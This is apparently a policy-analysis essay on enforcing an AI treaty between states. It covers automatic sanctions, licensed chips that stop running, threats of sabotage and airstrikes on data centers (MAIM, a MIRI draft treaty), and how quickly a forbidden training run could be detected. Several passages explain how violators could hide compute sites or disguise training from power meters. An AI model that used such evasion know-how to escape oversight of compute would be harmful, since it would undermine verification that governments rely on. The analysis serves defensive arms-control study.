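The threat of the penalty may have worked better than the penalty itself, since Iran largely kept to the limits while it was receiving sanctions relief. But an automatic penalty deters only while the other side still has the benefits it would take away. After 2018, American sanctions removed most of the economic benefit, so Iran had less to lose from the return of the UN measures. China's representative made this argument when he blamed Iran's breaches on the American withdrawal.

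### American sanctions after the nuclear tests of 1998

A national government can also bind itself to impose penalties, which the Security Council cannot block. A 1994 American law required sanctions on any state that exploded a nuclear device, other than the five recognized nuclear powers. The president had to cut off most aid, arms sales and government credit, oppose loans from international banks, and bar American banks from most lending to the offending government. He could delay the sanctions briefly but could not cancel them on his own.

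| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 11 and 13, 1998 | India tests nuclear weapons |
| May 13 | President Clinton imposes sanctions on India |
| May 28 and 30 | Pakistan tests nuclear weapons |
| May 30 | Clinton imposes sanctions on Pakistan |
| July 14 | A new law exempts government credit for food sales |
| October 21 | Congress lets the president waive many of the sanctions for a year |
| December 1 | Clinton waives some of them |
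| October 1999 | Congress makes the waiver power permanent |
| September 22, 2001 | President George W. Bush waives the remaining sanctions |

The penalties took effect as the law required, within days of the first test in each country, but they deterred neither government. India tested although the penalties had been law for four years, and Pakistan tested two weeks after seeing them imposed on India. Both governments thought the bomb was worth more than American aid and credit, and Pakistan was also responding to a rival's test. In the formula for the value of cheating, r was close to 1 but C was too small.

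The sanctions on India and Pakistan also began to weaken within weeks. Pakistan, a major buyer of wheat from the American Northwest, was about to place an order, so the Senate voted 98 to 0 to exempt food credits. Clinton would have found it hard to defy the sanctions law, but Congress could easily change it, and farmers were asking it to. In 2001 Bush needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, as Reagan had, and he lifted the last sanctions even though neither India nor Pakistan had given up its nuclear weapons.

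A treaty is harder to change than a statute because the other party has to agree. But this would do little to preserve a penalty if the other party were the one being penalized, since the violator would readily agree to cancel it.

### Chips that stop without permission

Engineers could go further and build the penalty into AI chips. Under one proposal, a small security processor on each chip would accept a digitally signed license that allowed the chip to run for a fixed time, perhaps 30 days. The processor would check the signature and count down, and the chip would stop or slow down if no new license arrived. The authority issuing the licenses could then punish a violator by not renewing them, without anyone having to enter the data center.

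Letting a violator's chip licenses lapse could reduce the gain it keeps from the violation, which most other penalties would not do. A violator needs chips to run a model as well as to train it. Without licenses, it would still have the model but could run fewer copies, unless it had enough smuggled or homemade chips without locks.

The effect depends on who holds the key that signs the licenses. For chips in China, the choices would include:

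| Who must sign a renewal | What Washington could do after a violation | What Beijing would fear |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | Stop the chips | A shutdown in any quarrel, such as one over Taiwan |
| Both governments | Stop the chips | The same, though it could stop American chips in return |
| Any two of the United States, China and a neutral body | Stop them if the neutral body agrees | A neutral body that leaned toward Washington |
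| China | Nothing | Nothing |

If both governments had to sign for all chips, a violator that lost its licenses would probably refuse to renew its accuser's licenses. Much of the world's AI computing could then stop within a month. That prospect might deter a violation, but it might also keep the other government from responding to one. The two-out-of-three rule is safer in this respect, but hackers and spies would have a strong reason to attack the neutral body.

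Companies have built some of the parts, but no publicly known system is fit for a treaty between rivals. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* described the complete system in April 2025 as a proposal. It said that security processors and tamper-resistant parts already existed, mostly for commercial use, but were likely to be too weak for this purpose because chipmakers are in a hurry and their customers are poor judges of security. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that lets customers check where their chips are but does not disable them. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about data center computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Developing locks that a government could not break might well take longer, because that government would have the chips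 in its own buildings.

Inspectors would also have to check the factories. The hardware paper suggests taking apart about one finished chip in a thousand, chosen at random. If somebody slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one.

Any state would have reason to refuse chips that a rival could switch off. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips contained hidden means of tracking or disabling them. Nvidia denied this and argued that hackers could exploit a kill switch. Washington would be just as unwilling to let Beijing have the means to disable chips that American banks and the Pentagon relied on. Showing the other side the design might not end its suspicions, because people have suspected the US National Security Agency of hiding weaknesses in two encryption standards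 that were published.

The hardware paper proposes putting two security processors on each chip, one from each side, and locking the chip if they disagree. Neither side could then secretly exempt its own chips, but a processor built to disagree on command could still shut down the other side's chips. The paper also proposes a baseline set of rules that would apply when the parties cannot agree on new ones. If the baseline let chips keep doing ordinary work, states would have less to fear from the lock, but a violator would also lose less.

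### Why an automatic penalty may keep governments quiet

The main objection to automatic penalties is that a government that does not want to impose the penalty can avoid declaring a violation. Reagan kept American aid to Pakistan flowing by certifying each year that it had no nuclear bomb. Another American law required an end to aid after a military coup against an elected government. When Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi in 2013, the Obama administration said the law did not oblige it to decide whether this was a coup.

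The six-year European delay over Iran fits the same pattern, although the three governments had other reasons for it. They hoped to revive the deal, and Iran was threatening to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty if they triggered snapback. In 1998 the United States could not stay silent about nuclear tests that India and Pakistan had announced themselves, so American officials and legislators softened the penalty afterwards. A secret training run would be much more like Pakistan's hidden enrichment than its public tests, so governments that detected one could easily keep quiet about it.

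Automatic penalties could still be useful despite this objection. In the earlier illustrative figures, an automatic penalty that raised the chance of a response after attribution from 50 to 90 percent would raise the overall chance from about 17 to about 30 percent, if nothing else changed. This gain would disappear entirely only if the chance of acknowledgement fell from 60 to about 33 percent. A mild penalty probably wouldn't cause so large a fall, but one that risked a financial crash or a new AI race easily could.

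A deadline can counteract the temptation to wait. The Europeans acted when they were about to lose the power to do so. An AI treaty could similarly make each side's concessions, such as a chip quota, lapse every six months unless the other side renewed them. But Reagan's certifications show that a leader who wants good relations will sign a renewal even when the evidence is against it. It might therefore be better for an inspectorate to decide whether the conditions for renewal have been met, although its mistakes would then automatically punish an innocent country.

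For that reason the automatic part should probably start small, with something like the enhanced inspection Daley suggests, which a government could trigger without fearing for its economy. If the inspectors confirmed the violation, a harsher penalty could follow, such as stopping the chip quota. The United States could stop its own deliveries alone, but if the penalty depended on a joint committee, China could refuse to appoint a chair, as it and Russia did over Iran.

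## Sabotage and military force as threatened responses

If Beijing blocked a joint committee from cutting off its chip quota, Washington might consider stopping the forbidden project on its own, with a cyberattack on the training run or, at the extreme, a missile strike on the data center. Beijing would have the same option against an American project. An attack requires no committee vote and targets the project itself, which most other penalties leave intact, but it could start a war.

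### The argument for mutual sabotage

The best-known proposal of this kind does not depend on a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published "Superintelligence Strategy" with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They predicted that great powers would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a play on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restated the argument in reply to critics. It has four premises:

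- A state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities, could develop new weapons faster than anyone else and might be able to neutralize its rivals' nuclear forces.
- Rivals could not trust its promises to use this power peacefully, so they would see the project as a threat to their survival. They would also fear that its developers might lose control of it.
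- The likeliest route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. This would probably take months or years, which leaves rivals time to disrupt it.
- Disruption is feasible, because large data centers are hard to put underground, security at AI companies is lax and the supply of advanced chips is fragile.

Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that states will be tempted to attack each other's projects whether or not anyone recommends it. They want governments to make this less dangerous by agreeing on a ladder of steps from mild to severe, discussing which activities would provoke an attack, and letting each other see what they are building. They also think the threat of sabotage could lead to a treaty, since a wary government would not accept a halt without a way to stop violators.

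### What a draft treaty would allow

The idea of bombing data centers to enforce an AI agreement is older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in *Time* that signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as noted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Four MIRI researchers have since included the use of force in a proposed treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and large groups of chips outside monitored sites.

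Article XII of the draft lets any member take "Protective Actions" when it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the rules, or is about to. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first. The attacker must publish its reasons, may not seize territory or overthrow a government, and must stop once the danger has passed. Other members promise not to retaliate.

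A member can attack without permission from the agreement's Executive Council, which reviews each action only afterwards. An inspection of a suspected site, however, requires the Council's consensus beforehand. The Council would at first consist of the United States and China, so China could block an inspection of the cold store, but the United States could still lawfully bomb it on its own judgment. If the Council also needs consensus to condemn an attack, the attacker could block that too.

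The draft applies the same rule to states that never joined. A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and accept that others may still attack if it later pursues superintelligence. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack. Many lawyers extend it to an attack that is about to happen, but applying it to a training run would stretch it much further. A treaty also cannot remove the legal rights of a country that has not signed it.

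Scher and colleagues reply that such threats exist anyway, and that writing them down strengthens deterrence and makes it possible to set limits. They cite as precedents the sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack on its centrifuges, the 2025 strikes on Iran, and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. They also cite the response to North Korea's 2006 nuclear test as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty, but in that case the Security Council imposed sanctions and did not use force.

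### Whether losing the project is penalty enough

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses about as much by abandoning its project as by having a rival destroy it. David Abecassis of MIRI, who helped write the draft treaty, likewise doubts that sabotage would do a determined rival enough harm to deter it. Iklé made the same objection to restorative responses.

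A violator loses what it spent if its project is successfully attacked, but the attempt can still be worthwhile. Suppose a project costs 20 and is worth 100 if it succeeds. If the chance that it is detected and successfully attacked is 0.45, the attempt has an expected value of 0.55 × 100 − 20, or 35. That chance would have to exceed 0.8 for the expected value to be negative.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the violator would also have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would slow it down. If protection cost another 40 and achieved nothing, the attempt would be worth −5. But if protection cut the chance of a successful attack to 0.2, the attempt would be worth 80 − 60, or 20. They add that a state that hardened its project and ignored every warning would reveal its intentions, and others could then consider "sober next steps". They do not specify these steps, which would have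 to include any punitive response.

### Seeing what to attack

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments cannot see rival AI projects well enough for MAIM to work, and that sudden advances could surprise them. Abecassis adds that a recursion might last only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give more time, and that poor visibility is dangerous in any AI race. They are right that MAIM did not create the problem, but a policy of attacking on suspicion would make mistakes more harmful.

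The evidence a government needs depends on the rule. An intelligence recursion is a way of doing research, and from a satellite, a data center used for it would look much like one serving customers. The MIRI draft has a simpler test, because it forbids keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. But 16 chips fit in an ordinary room, and the satellite software described earlier missed sites hundreds of times larger.

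Vague rules may still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. This is weak evidence that vague threats deter, since nobody knows how many governments wanted to launch such an attack. A country with thousands of data centers would also need clearer rules than one that only has to avoid attacking a foreign power grid.

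### Osirak and the effects of a successful strike

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors had not found it in breach. Israel attacked because it feared Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

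Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, so in a narrow sense the attack worked. Its effect on Iraq's pursuit of a bomb is less clear. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources for a 2011 study in *International Security*, concluded that the raid set off a determined secret weapons program that had not existed before. The raid also forced Iraq to enrich uranium, a slower and more difficult route. Iraq was still close to being able to build a weapon by 1991, and ending the program took a war and years of intrusive inspections.

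Another political scientist, Dan Reiter, had already argued that Osirak was a poor source of plutonium for weapons, because French technicians and inspectors would have been watching it. Defenders of the raid answer that Saddam Hussein would eventually have found a way to use the reactor, and might then have had a bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Nobody can rule this out, but the raid did not deter him from trying again, and it led him to hide the work and spread it over several sites.

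### Iran after the strikes of June 2025

The strikes on Iran are a closer parallel to what an AI treaty might face, because they followed an official finding. On June 12, 2025, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency declared Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors. That day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on June 13. Israel began bombing on June 13 and prevented the visit (Weiss 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*). The United States joined on June 22. The finding gave the attack some political cover but probably did not cause it, since Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024.

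Estimates of the damage varied widely. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months, while the CIA's director said rebuilding several key sites would take years. In July 2025 a Pentagon spokesman estimated a delay of up to two years. Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

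The disagreement was partly about what to count. The bombs wrecked buildings and centrifuges, but nobody outside Iran could say what had happened to the uranium it had already enriched. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026), Grossi told the Security Council on October 28, 2026, that his agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged sites since June 2025. The lack of repairs suggests a longer delay than the leaked assessment predicted. It may also mean that Iran feared another attack, or that it was working somewhere the agency could not see.

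The strikes did the most harm to inspections. Inspectors had been at work in Iran almost every day before the strikes, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. By November 2026 they had still not returned to the bombed sites, although Iran let them visit the Bushehr power plant. They could not locate the uranium enriched to 60 percent, which would be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, or another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. They had never seen the new plant at Isfahan and did not know exactly where it was. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly cautions that a failure to verify is not evidence that Iran has diverted the material.

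Iran blames the attacks for the inspectors' loss of access. It accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover, and it argued in November that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat. Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, said on November 15 that the agency probably wanted access to judge how well American weapons had worked. The strikes gave Iran a much stronger excuse for restricting inspectors, although it had been doing so for years before 2025 and its complaints are convenient for a government with something to hide.

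The first campaign did not satisfy the attackers either, and in February 2026 they began another war. Its opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The fighting also hit nuclear sites, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The war wound down in April, but talks on limiting Iran's nuclear work never began.

The uranium may have survived, which is the worrying part of the comparison for an AI treaty. A strike on the cold store would destroy the chips, but copies of a finished model could survive. A strike during the training run would achieve more, provided nobody had saved a recent copy elsewhere.

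If a treaty required the parties to exchange declarations, each side would also learn where the other's data centers are. A government that expected to be attacked after an adverse finding would have a reason to declare less and to keep inspectors out.

### The strike on North Korea that never happened

In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon and kept inspectors from taking the measurements that would have shown how much plutonium it had made in the past. The fuel contained enough plutonium for about five or six bombs. Defense Secretary William Perry had his staff prepare a plan to destroy the site, and they were confident it would work.

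They were much less confident about what would happen next. North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, and American commanders estimated that the first three months of a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops. President Clinton instead pursued sanctions and considered sending more troops. On June 16, while he was meeting his advisers, former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that North Korea was willing to freeze its nuclear program. The two governments signed an agreement in October, but it collapsed eight years later.

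The threat of force may have encouraged North Korea to negotiate, though its effect is hard to separate from that of Carter's visit and the prospect of sanctions. It is clearer why the United States did not attack. It could see the target, could probably destroy it and regarded the violation as extremely serious, but North Korea's conventional artillery alone was enough to make it hesitate.

### When the violator has nuclear weapons

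China's ability to retaliate is far greater than North Korea's was, and so is that of the United States. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a standard condition for a nuclear first strike. It pays only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where I is the cost of striking, π the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal and D the damage if the enemy strikes back. A higher D makes an attack less attractive, but a better chance of disarming the enemy makes it more so.

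An attack on a data center disarms nobody. Even if it succeeds completely, the victim keeps all its missiles. The earlier condition for imposing a penalty, V > L + H, therefore becomes

sV > L + H

where s is the chance that the attack stops the project, V the value of stopping it, L the attacker's own costs and H the expected harm from retaliation. With invented figures of 0.7 for s and 5 for L, the results are:

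| Target | Value of stopping the project (V) | Damage if the target retaliates | Attack pays if the chance of retaliation is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak state without nuclear weapons | 100 | 50 | Any level, even certainty |
| A nuclear power with a useful AI project | 100 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| A nuclear power whose AI might end the attacker's independence | 1,000 | 1,000 | 69.5% |

The threat against a nuclear power is therefore believable mainly if the attacker thinks its survival is at stake and the violator knows this. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes such a case, assuming that the first country to build AI equal to humans in every area would dominate completely and leave the loser no chance to strike back later. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question that assumption, noting that American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and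 Khoja reply that a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

Leaders might not believe this even if it were true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. Its one exception is that leaders might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also argues that governments might run that risk if they saw a threat to their sovereignty. Hendrycks and Khoja expect military planners to prepare attacks in any case, because that is their job. But having a plan does not show that a president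 would use it, as Clinton's decision not to use one in 1994 made clear.

Covert sabotage is easier to threaten than military force because it kills fewer people and the attacker can deny it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it deters even if the victim cannot prove who was responsible. But it tends to do less damage. Outside analysts estimated that Stuxnet ruined about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran had installed many times that number by 2015. A government that blames faulty equipment for a failed training run also won't know that the failure was a response to its violation.

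The victim may not treat sabotage as minor, either. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) urges the United States to commit in advance to sanctions and other responses if anyone steals its AI models or attacks its AI infrastructure. The United States would then be promising to punish the same acts that great powers are supposed to expect from one another under MAIM. The no-reprisal clause in the MIRI draft would formally resolve this conflict, but a government whose data centers had been attacked would be under great pressure to retaliate anyway.

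*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if better security made AI projects highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. But a company that leaves its systems vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service also exposes them to thieves.

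Some researchers at RAND propose making a rival's lead less frightening. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience, modeled on the measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Making a rival's lead less frightening would move a government from the last row of the table toward the middle one. The government would have less reason to start a war, but its threat to attack a violator would also be less credible.

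### Using force against third states

The threat is more credible against a country with no nuclear weapons and no powerful protector. If Washington and Beijing both wanted a treaty, they could jointly warn such a country that they would disable any secret project on its territory. They would rarely need to bomb anything, because they could first cut off its chips and trade. Scher and colleagues expect this kind of pressure to bring nearly all states into the agreement.

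Iraq and Iran were countries of roughly this type, and neither attack produced a lasting solution by itself. A government that wanted AI for its own survival might do what Saddam Hussein did after Osirak and start again in secret. Many other states have a protector. A large data center in the Persian Gulf might belong to an American company, and one in Southeast Asia to a Chinese company. An attack on either could turn a dispute with a small country into one between the United States and China.

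Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons, so the joint threat would be weakest against some of the states most likely to stay outside the treaty.

Between the United States and China, force is most useful if it does not require an attack on the other's soil. Scher and colleagues mention that important AI infrastructure could be moved to third countries, whose authorities could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. Police in the host country could then shut down infrastructure that might otherwise have to be destroyed with missiles. But each government would have to trust the host to resist pressure from the other, and neither is likely to send abroad the chips that its military depends on.

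## Whether a response could come in time

Timely warning means detecting a violation early enough for a response to deny the violator its gain. Police in a host country could shut down a data center within hours, but the order would have to reach them before the training run ended. A later response can still punish the violator, but the penalty then has to outweigh a benefit the violator already has.

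### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates how long a state would need to turn diverted nuclear material into finished metal parts for a weapon. In its 2022 glossary of safeguards terms, the IAEA assumes that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested the process and made the non-nuclear parts. Under these assumptions, the time allowed for detection should roughly equal this conversion time, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The last column of the table below gives the detection-time goals from the IAEA's 2001 glossary.

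| Diverted material | Time to make metal weapon parts | Goal for detecting the diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Oxides and other unirradiated compounds of these | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These goals leave other governments very little time to confirm a finding and agree on what to do. A state that diverted plutonium metal could finish the parts about three weeks before inspectors were due to detect the diversion. With the other materials, inspectors who only just met the goal might also report the diversion after the parts were ready. The state would still have to assemble the weapon, which would take time that the estimates leave out.

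The U.S. Congress's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* set a stricter standard. Officials deciding whether to let certain countries extract plutonium from American-supplied fuel had to give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would get timely warning of a diversion, "well in advance of the time" at which the country could make a bomb. The act also listed timely detection, timely sharing of the information and timely use of agreed procedures as separate aims, so Congress recognized that early detection does not guarantee an early response.

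Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard*, describes the standard's history from 1978 to 1996 as one of "systematic dismantling". GAO, the congressional audit office, found the executive branch's interpretation legally permissible. A deadline in an AI treaty could erode in the same way if enforcing it interfered with trade or diplomacy.

### How long a forbidden training run takes

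For AI, the equivalent of conversion time is the length of the training run. Take a run of 10^26 FLOP on chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. On 10,000 chips it lasts

10^26 / (10^4 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds

or about 290 days. On 100,000 chips it lasts about 29 days. The proposed bans on training runs start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and the time available varies just as widely:

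| Size of run (FLOP) | On 10,000 chips | On 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10^27 | 8 years | 290 days |

A stricter limit therefore gives the other side less time to stop a training run that barely exceeds it, although such a run would also produce a less capable model.

The calculation assumes that every chip works throughout the run and that adding chips shortens it in proportion. The figure of 4 × 10^14 operations a second assumes that each H100 achieves about 40 percent of its theoretical peak, which is about 10^15 at the precision often used for training. Breakdowns and slow connections between chips would lengthen the run, while faster chips or better algorithms would shorten it. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given capability, the two runs of 10^26 FLOP would take about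 145 and 14 days. If chips also doubled in speed, the runs would take about 72 and 7 days.

A violator can make a site harder to find by using fewer chips, but then has to hide it for longer. The satellite software described earlier could reliably find sites with as few as roughly 10,000 H100-class chips. A site with that many chips needs large cooling towers, which Koopmanschap and Barten note are rare on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use ordinary air-cooled equipment like that on a hospital or hotel, but would take about eight years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP.

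Concealment weakens this advantage. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. They note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much, so a state might be able to power a hidden site without the public grid.

Inspectors can also start searching before the training run begins. A large data center takes months or years to build and equip, so a treaty that banned unregistered sites would give them much longer to find a new one. The rule on radars had this advantage, since Krasnoyarsk was still years from working when Washington first complained. Inspectors would not have this extra time if the violator secretly converted an existing data center.

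### How long governments have taken to respond

The table below measures from a public event, an official finding or an accusation, so some governments had evidence earlier than it suggests.

| Case | Evidence or accusation | Response | Delay | Sources for the two dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan Shaykhun sarin attack | April 4, 2017 | American missile strike, April 7, 2017 | 3 days | UN and OPCW investigators; Pentagon |
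| Soviet return to nuclear testing | September 1, 1961 | American underground test, mid-September 1961 | 2 weeks | Ogle for both |
| Eastern Ghouta sarin attack | August 21, 2013 | Disarmament deal under threat of force, September 14, 2013 | 24 days | UN inspectors; The National |
| Latamenah attacks | OPCW names Syria, April 8, 2020 | Suspension of rights, April 21, 2021 | 1 year | OPCW; Asharq Al-Awsat |
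| Russia's 9M729 missile | Public accusation, July 2014 | American missile research, December 2017 | 3 years 5 months | State Department for both |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | American complaints, by August 1983 | Refusal to conclude START, August 1988 | 5 years | American statement after the 1988 review; National Security Decision Directive 312 |
| Iran's nuclear limits | Iran exceeds them, 2019 | Return of UN sanctions, September 27, 2025 | 6 years | United Nations; Arms Control Association |
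| Pakistan's nuclear program | "Incontrovertible intelligence", July 1982 | End of American certification, 1990 | 8 years | Wilson Center; Congressional Record |
| Soviet biological weapons | Intelligence assessment, March 1980 | No penalty, but first expert visits in January 1991 | Nearly 11 years | State Department; Hoffman |

Only the first three responses would have come within a 29-day training run. All three followed an attack or explosion that nobody could overlook. Two of them used or threatened force against Syria, a far weaker state, and in the third the United States already had test crews in Nevada. The response to the Krasnoyarsk radar took five years, long enough for 100,000 chips to complete about 60 runs of 10^26 FLOP.

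Even a 290-day training run would have ended before any of the other six responses came. But governments may be able to act faster than they did in these cases, because in several of them officials saw no urgent danger or wanted something else from the violator. In October 1962 President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba eight days after an American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles there. No treaty banned those missiles, but the case shows that a government can respond quickly to a secret program, even one run by a nuclear rival, if it thinks its safety is at stake. Officials who believed that a training run would give China a decisive advantage might act just as fast.

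### Why the available time may shrink

During a pause in AI development, countries may keep building data centers, so a government that cheats later can make faster progress than one that cheats at the start. Gan models this with a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. If the follower cheats at the start of the pause, it takes 12 months to catch up. This takes longer than six months because the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes and must rely more on its own research. If it waits a year before cheating, it catches up in 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it catches up in 5.7 months.

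The injured side has to detect the violation and restart its own program within that time. A rule requiring detection within a year would therefore be inadequate by one year into the pause. In Gan's main example, which includes the cost of monitoring, the agreement remains worthwhile to both countries for about 19 months, but for only about 11 if restarting takes two months.

If the follower country had as much computing power as the leader and relied entirely on its own research, it would catch up even faster, needing 4.4 months at the start of the pause.

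These results depend on assumptions. Gan takes the likely lag of four to eight months and the 12-month catch-up time from a 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Both figures are judgments, not measurements. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari say in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that AI capabilities change over cycles of 6 to 24 months. All these estimated periods are shorter than most of the delays in the historical table.

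### What a violator keeps after training

A finished model is a set of files that its owner can copy to another site in hours or days, so closing the data center afterwards does not deprive the owner of the model. Daley writes that a system provides "information, not a warning" if it catches the violator only after the violator has trained and copied the model.

A punished violator could therefore keep a large gain. In the formula for the value of cheating, suppose again that the gain is 100, the penalty is 150, the chance of detection is 0.9 and the chance of a response is 0.5. Cheating is then worthwhile if a punished violator can keep more than about 28 of the 100. If the violator keeps nothing when the response comes during training and 60 when it comes later, at least 54 percent of responses would have to come during training to deter the violation.

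A violator whose training run was stopped halfway could resume it elsewhere from a saved copy, because laboratories regularly save partly trained models so that they can recover from breakdowns. The violator would still need enough chips to finish, so inspectors would have to secure the chips as well as stop the run.

### Why a late response might still work

Running an AI model on a large scale also takes chips and power. Gan's model assumes that training, research and serving customers all compete for the same chips, so a violator cannot devote its whole stock to each. Suppose one copy of the AI model needs eight chips. A site with 100,000 chips could run 12,500 copies. If the other side closed that site and cut off rented computing abroad, leaving the violator with 800 hidden chips, the violator could run only 100 copies.

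How much this would hurt the violator depends on what it wanted the model for. A hundred copies would be too few to serve a national economy, but they might be enough to search for weaknesses in a rival's computer networks or to help researchers design the next model. A ban on exports of AI services would hurt a company looking for foreign customers much more than an army using the model in secret.

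The violator's lead may also be temporary. Suppose the injured country takes three months after the illegal run ends to detect it and decide what to do, one month to prepare its chips and another to train a model of the same size. The violator would then have the only such model for about five months. If it gained little in those five months, a penalty that lasted for years could still make it regret the violation.

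In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats throughout a three-year pause overtakes the waiting leader. But the leader is still first to reach AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field, because it progresses much faster once it restarts. Gan therefore notes that the cheating would not be decisive if what mattered was reaching that AI first. The follower could still gain a decisive advantage if it could use its temporary lead before the leader gets there.

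Gan assumes that more capable models speed up AI research, so that the same computing power eventually produces progress ten times as fast as at the start. If that is right, the violator's lead could also grow within five months. A late response is most likely to work when the model has ordinary commercial uses and needs many chips, and least likely to work when a few copies can quickly produce a better model.

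### Responding while the run is under way

Daley proposes three remedies: monitoring during training, a rapid process for challenging a suspected violator, and graduated consequences. Monitoring looks most promising at sites that inspectors already know about. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter outside the operator's control that detects training by its regular rise and fall in power use. Over a day, it caught at least 87 percent of runs that used the best disguise they found. In small-scale tests, that disguise increased the computation needed by 93 to 267 percent. If the same increase applied to a 29-day run, the disguise would lengthen it to between 56 and 106 days.

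These results come from simulated power data, and no meter can monitor a site that inspectors have not found. The simulation also had a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts. If each of these sites were tested once a day, inspectors could expect about 180 false alarms a year. Inspectors should therefore visit a site after an alarm before any penalty is imposed.

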